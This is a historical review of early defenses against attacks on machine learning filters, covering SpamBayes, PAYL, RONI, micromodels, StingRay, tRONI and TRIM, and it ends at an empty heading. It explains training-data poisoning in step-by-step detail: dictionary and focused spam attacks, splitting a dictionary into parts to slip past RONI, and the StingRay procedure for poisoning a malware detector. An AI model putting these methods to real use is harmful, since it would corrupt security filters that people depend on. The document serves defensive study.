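# The first defenses proposed for machine learning under attack, 2004 to 2012

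## The learning filters of 2004 to 2012 and the attacks on them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that face opponents who profit from the systems' mistakes and choose some of the data the systems read. Spammers try to get past spam filters, for example, and intruders try to evade software that watches networks for break-ins. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) trace the field's first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam message could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. Wider interest came only in 2014, when researchers found that neural networks for recognizing images had the same weakness. By then, people working on spam and intrusion had spent ten years on attacks and defenses.

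Filter makers had turned to machine learning partly because handwritten rules could not keep up with spammers. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away, and in 2005, as Biggio and Roli recount, they moved their text into attached images. Filter makers added software that reads text in images, and spammers covered the images with random noise. A program that learns from examples can adapt to such changes without anyone rewriting its rules, but it also learns from the examples an opponent sends it.

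### A spam filter and an anomaly detector

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads by 2008. It grew out of *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), which proposed judging a message by the spam probabilities of its individual words. Graham reported that his own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. To train SpamBayes, the user supplies examples of spam and "ham" (the mail people want), and the program counts how many messages of each kind contain each word. The presence of a word in a message is a feature, a measured property that the classifier uses. The program combines the scores of the words in a new message and labels it spam, ham or unsure.

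A network anomaly detector builds a model of normal traffic and flags whatever lies too far from it. It needs no labeled examples of attacks, so it may catch attacks that nobody has seen before. PAYL, the detector that Wang and Stolfo (2004) introduced in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in the contents of packets sent to a server. During training, it records the average and standard deviation of each byte value's frequency, separately for each service and packet length. To score a new packet, it divides each frequency's distance from the average by the standard deviation (plus a small constant, to avoid dividing by zero) and adds up the 256 results. It raises an alert if the total passes a threshold. A threshold of 256 lets every byte value stray by one standard deviation. In one case, on web traffic, Wang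 and Stolfo reported nearly 100% accuracy with false alarms on 0.1% of normal packets.

For mathematical analysis, researchers preferred a simpler version of the same idea, the centroid detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010) examined in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector stores only the mean c of the normal data points and raises an alarm for any new point x whose distance from c exceeds a fixed radius r.

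Both kinds of system must keep training, because people's mail changes and network traffic changes from hour to hour. Hindle's *An Introduction to the Spambayes Project* describes a set-up that trains on new mail at 2:21 every morning and learns from any message the user has moved to another folder. Hindle warns that a spam message trained as ham, or the reverse, "will throw off the classifier". Wang and Stolfo wanted PAYL to run with little or no human intervention, so they designed it to add new traffic to its averages and gradually give old traffic less weight. Operators would not willingly give up this convenience, but it lets data from strangers into the training set with little or no checking.

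### Kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a classification of attacks whose outline the field still uses. It divides attacks mainly by when the attacker interferes.

A training-time attack changes what a system learns by placing data in its training set. The survey *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words can't tell the two messages apart, so training on the harmless one as ham makes it more likely to let the pitch through. The early papers call such attacks causative, but most researchers now call them poisoning.

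A test-time attack alters the input, without changing the model, so that the model misjudges it. "Test time" here means any moment at which a trained system judges something new. For example, a spammer may replace a telltale word with a synonym or pad an advertisement with words typical of ordinary mail, and may first send trial messages to find out what gets through. Such attacks were formerly called exploratory and are now called evasion. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion and poisoning among the main classes of attack in its taxonomy, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the same two terms to organize its review of earlier attacks.

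Attacks also differ in how specific their targets are. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few chosen ones, as when a spammer needs one particular advertisement to arrive or a contractor wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder. An indiscriminate attack aims at errors in general. A spammer with a hundred versions of an advertisement is satisfied if any of them passes, and someone who wants the user to switch the filter off does not care which legitimate messages it blocks. Attacks can fall anywhere between these two extremes.

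These examples include two kinds of damage, which Barreno and colleagues distinguished in 2006. An integrity attack gets the system to accept harmful input. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually by making the system block harmless input, that the system becomes useless.

An attacker can gradually corrupt the anomaly detector through its training data. Suppose he has an exploit that lies three radii from the centre of the ball. He sends a packet that lies exactly on the edge of the ball, in the direction of the exploit. The detector accepts it as normal and averages it in, which moves the centre a little towards the exploit. If the detector gives each new point a weight of 1/n, the shift is r/n. With n at 1,000, about 2,000 such packets move the centre the necessary two radii, provided that no ordinary traffic arrives to pull it back. The exploit then counts as normal. In 2006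 Barreno and colleagues gave their model detector an obvious precaution, retraining it only on points it had accepted. This does not stop the attack, because the detector accepts every one of these packets.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker eavesdrops and therefore knows the model exactly, including its centre. Wang and Stolfo had counted on the attacker's ignorance, since normal traffic differs from site to site and an intruder would have to eavesdrop for a long time to imitate it. Kloft and Laskov's assumption is better for anyone who has to rely on such a detector. A case study in 2006 had already shown that attackers could disguise their packets as normal traffic well enough to deceive PAYL.

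### How ten messages silence a word

The scoring rule in SpamBayes is simple enough to follow by hand. Robinson (2003), in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, starts from two shares: b, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and g, the share of ham messages that contain it. The raw score is

p = b / (b + g)

The score runs from 0 for a word found only in ham to 1 for a word found only in spam. The formula uses the shares of spam and ham messages that contain the word, not the raw counts, so receiving nine spams for every real message does not by itself push all scores towards 1.

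Rare words make trouble for the raw score. A word that has occurred once, in a spam, would get a score of 1, as if its next appearance were certain to be in spam too. Robinson therefore blends the raw score with a prior, a guess made before seeing any data:

f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word never seen, and s is the strength of that assumption, expressed as a number of messages. He suggests starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1.

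If a filter has trained on 500 spam and 500 ham messages, and a word occurs in 10 of the ham messages and none of the spam, then b and p are 0, n is 10, and f is 0.5/11, or about 0.045. The word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends ten messages containing the word, and the filter trains on them as spam. The word is now in 10 of 510 spam messages, so b is 0.0196, while g is still 0.02. The raw score p rises to 0.495, n to 20, and f to about 0.495.

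SpamBayes scores a message using at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores every word with a score between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.495, the word therefore no longer counts at all. Ten further attack messages would raise its score to about 0.65 and make it evidence of spam. The size of the change depends on how often a word has already appeared in ham and spam. The same ten messages would raise a word found in 100 ham messages and no spam only from 0.005 to 0.09, but would raise a word new to the filter from 0.5 to 0.95.

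To score a whole message, SpamBayes runs two statistical tests on its words, using the statistician R. A. Fisher's method for combining many probabilities into one. The first test gives a number H, which is close to 0 when the message has many words typical of ham. The second gives S, which is close to 0 when it has many words typical of spam. The message score is (1 + H − S)/2. By default, a score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything between is unsure. A message with five words like the one above, and no others that count, scores about 0.0003 before the attack and reaches the inbox. After the attack, none of its words count, so it scores 0.5 and the filter marks it unsure. This is nearly as bad for the user as a wrong spam label, because they now have to search the unsure mail for real messages.

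Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, built two attacks on this arithmetic. They assumed that the attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and that the victim always trains on the attack messages as spam. The second assumption makes the attack practical, because even a careful user who labels every message by hand will correctly label these as spam.

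The score of one word does not depend on which other words the message contains, and the score of a future message never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Adding another word to an attack message therefore never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would ideally send a message containing every possible word, and in practice he can send a dictionary. This indiscriminate attack is called the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more harm because it includes slang and common misspellings. Either version made the filter not worth using when the attack messages made up about 1% of the training set. The messages are conspicuously long, though. At 2% of the training set, the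 Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

The focused attack is the targeted counterpart, meant to block one particular message the attacker expects. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a customer spam full of rival bidders' names, products and employees. He need not know the exact text of the competing bid, because every word he guesses correctly helps. Names also tend to be rare in the training set, so their spam scores shift the most. The attack messages can be short, and they have almost no effect on how the filter treats the victim's other mail, so the victim has little reason to suspect the filter.

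### The defenses proposed in 2006 and 2010

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues matched three defensive techniques to their classes of attack. The table below shows their scheme, with "training-time" and "test-time" in place of their own terms.

| Attack | Defenses where the aim is to get something harmful accepted | Defenses where the aim is to make the system unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Training-time, targeted | Regularization, randomization | Regularization, randomization |
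| Training-time, indiscriminate | Regularization | Regularization |
| Test-time, targeted | Information hiding, randomization | Information hiding |
| Test-time, indiscriminate | Information hiding | No separate entry |

Regularization adds a penalty for complexity when fitting a model. The learner chooses the model with the smallest sum of training errors plus λ times complexity, where λ sets the balance between the two. Barreno and colleagues expected the penalty to smooth out irregularities in the model that an attacker might exploit, and to make the result depend more on prior knowledge and less on data the attacker may have supplied.

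Robinson's prior already gives SpamBayes a penalty of this kind, and the worked case shows roughly what a heavier one would do. If the strength s is raised from 1 to 20, a word that the filter has never seen reaches only 0.67 after ten attack messages, instead of 0.95. But the word from the ten ham messages starts at 0.33 instead of 0.045 and still ends near 0.5, where SpamBayes ignores it. The stronger prior makes it harder to turn words against legitimate mail, but it doesn't keep good evidence from disappearing, and it weakens that evidence even when there is no attack. Barreno and colleagues noted the general tradeoff that the more a learner relies on prior information, the less it can adapt to real changes.

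The 2006 paper proposes randomization as a defense against targeted attacks. An attacker who wants one particular point misclassified has to move the boundary between normal and harmful just past that point. This takes more work if the boundary's position is partly random and the attacker gets only imperfect feedback. Randomization also causes more errors on ordinary data, and the paper leaves open how much to use.

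Information hiding means keeping the training data, the features or the state of the model secret from the attacker. Barreno and colleagues assumed the algorithm to be public, as is standard practice in security. They also wrote that it was unclear how much a defender gains by keeping the training set secret when the attacker already knows something about the problem.

Barreno and colleagues also suggested defenses that are not in their table. A defender could test the system on known intrusions after each retraining and treat a jump in misses as a sign of poisoning. The defender could also watch for clusters of inputs close to the boundary, which might mean that somebody is exploring it, or feed the attacker false information. Barreno and colleagues called all of this "speculative work", ran no experiments on any of these defenses, and left their effectiveness in practice to future research.

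By 2010 the survey by Barreno and colleagues listed more defenses, some of them backed by evidence. It included careful choice of features as a defense against test-time attacks, with examples from other groups. Sculley and colleagues had matched words inexactly, so that misspellings no longer hid them, and Globerson and Roweis had trained a classifier to withstand the removal of its most useful features. An intrusion detector called Anagram tested randomly chosen parts of each packet, so an attacker had to disguise the whole packet. The survey also suggested randomized answers and limited or even false feedback to hinder attackers who learn by sending trial inputs.

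The bigger change was in defenses against training-time attacks. The 2006 table had listed none that examine the training data itself. Barreno and colleagues now proposed one of their own, RONI (reject on negative impact), which drops a training point if adding it lowers accuracy on a quiz set of trusted labeled examples. They tested it on SpamBayes. They also borrowed two methods from other fields. Statistics provided estimators that a small share of bad data cannot move far, and game theory provided a way to weight several classifiers, or "experts", by their past performance, so that an attack has to succeed against the whole set. They still described the work on defenses as "more tentative" than the rest, and warned that making an algorithm more robust against the worst case usually makes it less effective on average. This loss is a defense's clean cost, meaning the accuracy it loses or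 the computing time it adds when nobody is attacking.

Anyone choosing among these proposals today needs to know, for each one, what its inventors claimed and on what evidence, how later attacks affected it, and whether defenders use it now.

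## Rejecting training points that lower accuracy

RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) drops training messages that make a spam filter worse at sorting trusted mail. The defender doesn't need to know what an attack looks like, but RONI also drops messages that aren't part of an attack if they make the filter less accurate.

### The procedure

Nelson and colleagues tried a first version in 2008, and Barreno and colleagues gave the full procedure in 2010. It starts from a set of labeled mail that the user trusts, and handles each new message as follows:

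1. Set aside some of the trusted mail, chosen at random, as a calibration set.
2. From the rest, draw several pairs of small sets, each pair consisting of a training set and a quiz set with no message in common.
3. For each pair, train one filter on the training set and another on the training set plus the new message.
4. Run both filters on the quiz set. Count how many spam messages each one labels as spam (the true positives) and how many ham messages each one labels as ham (the true negatives), and note how the new message changes the two counts.
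5. Average the changes over all the pairs.
6. Put every calibration message through steps 3 to 5, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the counts. Work out the median and the standard deviation of these changes.
7. Reject the new message if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the median.

The two counts need separate checks because an attack can lower one and raise the other. When an attacker sent an English dictionary as 1% of the training messages, the share of ham that SpamBayes labeled correctly fell from 97% to 66%, but the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 98%. On a quiz set that is half spam, overall accuracy would fall by only 6.5 percentage points. Checking the count of true positives guards against the opposite attack, which gets spam into the inbox. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on SpamBayes in *Misleading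 Learners* (2009).

### Results on SpamBayes

Both Berkeley papers used mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which has 52,790 spam and 39,399 ham messages and is based on the mail of the energy company Enron. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues first measured the attacks' effect on an undefended filter. With 10,000 training messages, a dictionary attack using the Usenet word list made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of ham when the attacker controlled 1% of the training set. They tested the focused attack on an inbox of 5,000 messages with 20 randomly chosen targets. An attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words changed the label of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the training mail, but they are 6% of 5,000.) With 100 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

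Nelson and colleagues then tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven kinds of dictionary attack, using five random draws of 20 training messages and 50 quiz messages. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly labeled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4, so any cutoff between those numbers separated the two groups perfectly. They called the experiment preliminary. All the candidates were spam, so the test could not show how much ham RONI would reject. One added message can easily change a filter trained on only 20, and even ordinary spam caused losses of up to 4.4 ham messages, more than a sixth of the roughly 25 in the quiz set.

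The 2010 experiment was larger. Barreno and colleagues used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with 50 calibration messages and paired sets of 100 training and 100 quiz messages. They tested 1,000 more ordinary messages as candidates for training, to measure how much the defense hurt the filter when there was no attack, and then tested attack messages. The table gives the share of legitimate messages that the filter labeled as ham when attack messages made up 1% of the training set. For the focused attack, it counts only the targeted messages.

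| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet list | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 20% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | 0% | 21% |

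RONI rejected every dictionary message. Each one changed the counts by more than five standard deviations, well past the cutoff of three. Against focused attacks, RONI removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed them all. When he had guessed 30% or more, most targets were still lost. Messages that attack a single target with all its words are nearly identical, so RONI probably accepts or rejects them together, which would explain why it removed a quarter of them and saved about a fifth of the targets.

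The defense also made the filter less accurate on ham when there was no attack. RONI rejected 2.8% of the ordinary ham and 3.1% of the ordinary spam. After retraining without these messages, the filter labeled 95% of ham correctly instead of 97%. Most of the difference was ham labeled unsure, but 0.3% of ham was labeled spam, up from none. The share of spam the filter caught rose from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary messages resemble attack messages, and that training on them makes the filter less accurate.

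Some of their figures disagree. The discussion gives the ham accuracy without RONI as 98%, but the table of results gives 97%. The description of the set-up gives three pairs of training and quiz sets, but the discussion of the computation required gives five. After RONI, the outcomes for the focused attack with 10% of the words guessed add up to more than 102%, which is more than rounding can explain. These discrepancies don't affect the contrast between the two attacks, but they make it hard to interpret a difference of one or two points in how much accuracy RONI loses when there is no attack.

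### What the defender has to choose

The effect of a single message is easier to see in a smaller training set. For example, a word might occur in a tenth of all ham and in no spam. In a training set of 20, half of it spam, one attack message containing the word raises its score from 0.25 to 0.48, and SpamBayes starts to ignore the word. In a set of 100 the score rises from 0.08 to 0.21, and in a set of 10,000 from 0.001 to 0.003, so a defender who tested each message against the full inbox would hardly notice the change. One message among 100 is a contamination of about 1%, so its effect indicates what ten such messages would do to an inbox of 1,000. But smaller sets also make ordinary messages look harmful, as the 2008 experiment showed, because any message can change the answers of a filter trained on so few messages.

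Using more and larger quiz sets makes the measurement steadier and covers more kinds of mail, but takes more computing time. With three pairs, testing 1,000 new messages means training 3,000 extra filters and sorting 300,000 quiz messages, whereas ordinary training builds only one filter. Barreno and colleagues found that RONI lengthened training by two orders of magnitude, but they had not optimized their program, and the tests can run in parallel.

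The threshold determines how much ordinary mail the defender rejects. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about one message in 740 would be more than three standard deviations below the median on any one count, but RONI rejected about one ordinary message in 33. Ordinary mail seems to produce large drops more often than a normal distribution predicts, or 50 calibration messages are too few to estimate the spread. A stricter threshold would catch weaker attacks but reject more ordinary mail.

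The trusted labels are the hardest part to supply. If the attacker already has messages in the supposedly trusted mail, RONI may fail at once. A training set of 100 messages drawn from mail that is 1% dictionary messages has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A filter trained on that set already loses much of the ham that dictionary messages could make it lose, so one more does little further harm and appears harmless. The defender can check the trusted mail by hand, which takes work, or use old mail from before any likely attack, which goes out of date. Barreno and colleagues warn that RONI may also reject a new type of spam, correctly labeled by the user, because it resembles the ham in the training set more than the spam. The filter would then be slow to learn the changes it is retrained to follow. They could not say how often this would happen.

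### Why the quiz set misses targeted attacks

A dictionary message raises the scores of words that occur in almost all mail, so it lowers the filter's accuracy on almost any quiz set. A focused attack raises the scores of the words in one future message, so the filter sorts the quiz set as well as before unless the set has messages that share many of those words. When the attacker guesses more of the words correctly, the attack is easier to detect because it includes more words that other messages also use, which is why the share of rejected messages rose from 7% to 25%.

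Larger quiz sets provide limited help. If one ham message in 1,000 resembles the target, three quiz sets with 50 ham messages each will include such a message only about one time in seven, and averaging over the three sets will dilute the effect of misclassifying it. A customer who knows that competing bids are at risk could put earlier bids into every quiz set. Neither Berkeley paper tested this, and it only works for mail that the defender knows in advance is important.

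### The reaction of the SpamBayes community

The attack paper soon reached the people who used and maintained the filter. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Mason (2008) noted that a technical report had described a very similar attack in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since. He wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each message. He also thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. A week later Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he trained the filter by hand in Outlook.

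Nothing in this exchange or in the two Berkeley papers indicates that SpamBayes or any other working filter adopted RONI. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues still regarded it as an open question whether the defense was worth using, which depends on how likely an attack is and how much computing time the defender can spare. There is some evidence against Mason's view that spammers were leaving the method alone. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reproduces real emails that he found "suspiciously similar to dictionary or focused attacks". Some consist largely of rare words, and none contains an advertisement. He thought that training on such messages would probably turn the rare words into signs of spam, though it is unknown whether the senders intended this.

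### Small harms that add up

Mason's limit on words per message would force a dictionary attacker to send more messages. With a limit of 1,000 words, sending the 90,000-word Usenet list once would take 90 messages. The attacker could still do this, and splitting the list also works against RONI, which judges each message on its own.

Suppose a quiz set has 50 ham messages. Training on an ordinary message changes the number that the filter labels correctly by a median of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so RONI rejects any message that lowers the number by more than 1.5, or three standard deviations. RONI rejects a message containing the whole dictionary because it lowers the number by 10. The attacker then splits the dictionary into ten parts and sends each as a separate message. If each part lowers the number by 1, RONI accepts all ten, although together they lower it by 10, as the whole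 dictionary did.

In a real inbox of 1,000 messages, each attack message counts for about a tenth as much as in RONI's training set of 100. Without RONI, the attacker could have done the full damage with ten messages that each contained a whole dictionary, about 1% of the training mail. If he splits the dictionaries into parts to get past RONI, he needs about 100 messages, or 9%. In this example, RONI makes the attacker send ten times as many messages but sets no upper limit on the total damage.

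These numbers are invented, and they assume that the effects add up, so that ten messages which each make the filter misclassify one ham message make it misclassify ten together. In SpamBayes the true total could be higher or lower. A ham message with several good words may survive the loss of one or two and be misclassified only when most of them are gone. Each part of the dictionary might then do no harm in RONI's test, while the ten together do a great deal. The total could be lower because two parts may each be enough to make the filter misclassify the same ham message, which counts only once. Anyone relying on RONI therefore has to test it against groups of messages as well as single ones.

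### Checking the finished model

A defender can look for harm that training points cause together by testing the filter after it has trained on all of them. Barreno and colleagues proposed this for intrusion detectors in 2006. Their test set would contain several known intrusions, variants of these intrusions, and random points similar to them. If the retrained detector misses disproportionately many of them, someone may have tampered with the training data.

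The check needs only one run through the test set for each retraining, so it takes far less computation than RONI, and it would measure the joint effect of the ten dictionary parts. A spam filter's test set would also need known ham, because the dictionary attack makes the filter block good mail and catch more spam. The check cannot identify which training points caused the problem. The defender can return to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever else it has learned since, or search the new data by other means.

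The defense will also miss an attack aimed at an input unlike anything in the test set. The test set includes the variants and random points to reduce this gap. When an attacker moves the centre of a centroid detector towards an exploit, the detector also starts to accept points near that exploit. If one of those points is in the test set, the defender may notice the shift even without having seen the exploit.

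### Letting slices of time vote

RONI and the test set both need examples with reliable labels. Operators of network anomaly detectors seldom have them, because nobody can label millions of packets by hand. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed a filter that needs no labels. It relies on their assumption that, over a long enough period, any particular attack appears only briefly. A worm, for example, spreads fast and then fades as administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines.

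Their method divides the training traffic into slices of a few hours and trains a separate small detector, a micromodel, on each slice. Every micromodel then labels every packet 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. The packet's score is the average of these labels, either unweighted or with more weight given to micromodels trained on more packets. Packets that score no more than a threshold V go into the cleaned training set for the final detector. The rest go into a separate "abnormal model" of traffic that the site rarely sees.

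An attack present in only one slice looks normal to the micromodel trained on that slice but abnormal to the others. If a share q of equally weighted micromodels has learned the attack, the attack packet scores about 1 − q, and the method removes it when 1 − q exceeds V. With V at 0.35, an attacker has to get his packets into at least 65% of the slices. A lower V makes this harder but discards more rare normal traffic.

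Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. The traffic contained real attacks on a web forum program. They trained 100 micromodels on the first 300 hours, using three hours for each. They then cleaned the next 100 hours, trained the final detector on the result, and tested it on the last 100. They ran the experiment with PAYL and with Anagram, a detector that learns which short byte sequences occur in normal traffic.

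| Detector and server | Attack packets detected, raw data | Attack packets detected, cleaned data | False alarms, raw data | False alarms, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| PAYL, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| PAYL, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
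| PAYL, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without cleaning, Anagram detected nothing because its training data contained the same attacks, which it had learned as normal. Cleaning the data fixed this completely but increased false alarms. On the server www, the false alarm rate of 0.34% on about 656,000 test packets amounts to some 2,200 alarms, compared with 70 real attack packets. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspicious packets to a slower copy of the server, instrumented to recognize actual attacks, so that nobody has to look at every alarm. Cleaning sharply reduced PAYL's false alarms on the server lists, because the raw data had given it a bad model for packets of one particular length. These results are for the settings of V that gave the best detection, so an operator who has to choose V without knowing where the attacks are may do worse.

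The method depends on attacks being brief. When Cretu and colleagues placed one of the forum attacks in every slice and in the data for the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. Its false alarms did not increase, so the operator had no warning. To do the same, an attacker only has to keep sending the same packets throughout the training period. Varying the attack was less effective. When Cretu and colleagues put 20 differently disguised pieces of attack code into every slice, all the micromodels still classified 100 further samples as abnormal.

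To counter persistent attacks, they suggested that sites exchange their abnormal models. A packet that looks normal at one site but matches another site's abnormal model then becomes suspect. They tested this by poisoning one of three servers at a time and leaving the other two clean. The poisoned servers detected 45% to 52% of attack packets before the exchange and 100% after it. Deleting the shared patterns from the poisoned model took less than half a minute but at least roughly doubled the false alarms, because traffic that is rare at one site may be ordinary at another. Checking the training packets again and retraining avoided the extra false alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes.

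The exchange helps only if the attacker has not poisoned all the partners during the same period. It also lets a dishonest partner label a site's legitimate traffic as abnormal and so have the site remove it from its own training data. Cretu and colleagues left defending against such partners to later work.

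## What later poisoning attacks did to training-data filters

The Berkeley group tested RONI against dictionary and focused attacks, neither of which was designed to get past it. In 2018, ten years after the first version of RONI, four research groups published harder tests of training-data filters. Two designed attacks to get around the filters' rules, and the other two tried RONI on kinds of learning very different from spam filtering.

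### StingRay

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues presented StingRay, a targeted training-time attack in which each poison point does little harm on its own. Their attacker can put data into the training set but cannot choose the labels. This handicaps someone attacking a malware detector, who needs analysts or antivirus programs to label the poison as harmless. In the focused spam attack, by contrast, the attacker wanted the victim to label the attack messages as spam.

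One of their examples is an attacker who has written a malicious Android app and wants a detector to let it through. He trains a surrogate model, his own stand-in for the detector, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a harmless app that resembles the malicious one.
2. Copy a few randomly chosen features of the malicious app into it, such as the permission to change the phone's contacts. Suciu and colleagues copied ten.
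3. Estimate how much harm the altered app would do on its own, and discard it if the harm exceeds a limit.
4. Repeat until the surrogate classifies the malicious app as harmless, or until the budget of poison apps runs out.
5. Call off the attack if the surrogate has become noticeably worse at judging other apps.

Each poison app has a different few of the malicious app's features, so together they train the detector to associate all these features with harmless apps. The attack is similar to splitting the dictionary into ten parts, except that it targets one input.

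Suciu and colleagues tested whether such apps would get the label the attacker needs by altering thousands of apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal still rated harmless, 10,536 (89%) were also rated harmless.

They then attacked four classifiers: the Android detector, a neural network that recognizes objects in images, a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, partly from Twitter posts, and a program that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. The Android attack used at most 425 poison apps, about 0.5% of the training set. It succeeded in half of 1,717 attempts, with 77 poison apps on average, and the detector kept 99% of its performance on other apps.

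Suciu and colleagues tested three defenses: RONI, the micromodels of Cretu and colleagues, and tRONI (target-aware RONI), a variant of RONI that Suciu's team devised. tRONI judges a training point by its effect on how the attacker's target is classified, instead of using a quiz set as RONI does. It draws several small training sets on which a classifier gets the target right, adds the point to each, and retrains. It rejects the point if too large a share of the new classifiers get the target wrong.

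The table gives the share of successful attacks that each defense repaired. The figures in parentheses show how much of the classifier's original performance remained after the defense.

| Classifier | Attacks that succeeded | Repaired by RONI | Repaired by tRONI | Repaired by micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 50% | 0% (98%) | 15% (98%) | None: rejected all training data |
| Exploit prediction | 6% | 0% (97%) | 40% (67%) | 0% (33%) |
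| Breach prediction | 34% | Ran out of time | 20% (96%) | 55% (91%) |
| Images | 70% | Too slow to run | Too slow to run | No reliable dates |

The micromodels did best on breach prediction, where many features describe how an organization's record changes over time. On exploit prediction they found the poisoned records, but they also discarded much of the data on flaws that criminals had actually exploited, so the classifier lost two thirds of its performance. Applying RONI or tRONI to the image network would have taken over 50,000 training runs for each rejection threshold tested.

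The test put RONI at somewhat of a disadvantage. Suciu and colleagues assumed that the defender has no trusted data, so their version used the possibly poisoned training set instead and lowered its threshold step by step as it cleaned the data. On malware, RONI also finished in time for only 97 of the roughly 860 successful attacks. Still, trusted data would probably not have helped much, because the poisoned detector classified other apps almost as well as before. A quiz set of other apps would therefore have shown almost no loss.

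tRONI needs to know the target and its correct label. A defender normally learns these only after the attack has worked and somebody has noticed the mistake, so tRONI can help to trace the poison after an incident but cannot prevent one. Suciu and colleagues also found that a lower threshold caught steadily more poison but rejected more clean data too. The attacker can respond by making each point weaker and adding more of them.

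### RONI on regression, and TRIM

A regression model predicts a number instead of a class. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied models that predict house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Their indiscriminate attacks adjusted the features of each poison point, and often its label, to increase the model's error as much as possible. When poison made up 20% of the training data, the attack changed the predicted warfarin dose by a median of 139% in one type of model.

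RONI did not reliably help. For ridge regression, a common type of linear model, Jagielski and colleagues report that RONI made the error 18% larger than it was with no defense. They explain that RONI finds only points with a large individual effect, and that their poison resembled ordinary data. This explains why RONI left the poison in, but the larger error means it must also have removed useful points. That probably happened because the quiz sets, which had 50 points each, could include poison. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random quiz set would contain about ten poison points, and good training points that contradict them would look harmful.

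Jagielski and colleagues proposed a different defense, TRIM, which needs no quiz set. The defender specifies n, the number of clean training points. TRIM fits a model to n randomly chosen points, finds the n points in the whole training set that this model predicts best, fits a new model to those, and repeats the last two steps until the error stops changing.

A model that always predicts the average of its training values shows how this works. Suppose the values are 4, 5, 5 and 6, plus a poisoned 10, and the defender says that four are clean. If TRIM happens to start with 5, 5, 6 and 10, the model predicts 6.5. The 10 is furthest from 6.5, so TRIM drops it and refits the model on the other four values, and the model now predicts 5. The next round selects the same four values, so the procedure stops.

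TRIM may keep some poison, but only points that lie close to the model's predictions, so they do little to distort it. Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the remaining damage. Let α be the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones. For ordinary regression without a complexity penalty, on at least a share 1 − α of the clean points, the best solution to TRIM's problem has an average squared error at most 1/(1 − α) times that of a model trained on clean data alone. With one poison point for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25, and the guarantee does not cover the remaining fifth of the clean points. It also assumes that TRIM finds the best possible subset, which the procedure cannot ensure.

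In the experiments, TRIM did better than its guarantee. In every test with ridge regression and LASSO, another linear method, its error was at most 1% higher than that of the unpoisoned model. On house-price data it took 0.02 seconds, compared with almost 16 for RONI. But Jagielski and colleagues tested it against attacks optimized for undefended models, so the results do not show how TRIM would perform against poison designed to have small prediction errors. The defender also has to know how many poison points there are. If the estimate is too low, TRIM has to keep some poison, and if it is too high, TRIM discards clean data.

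### Staying inside an outlier filter's limits

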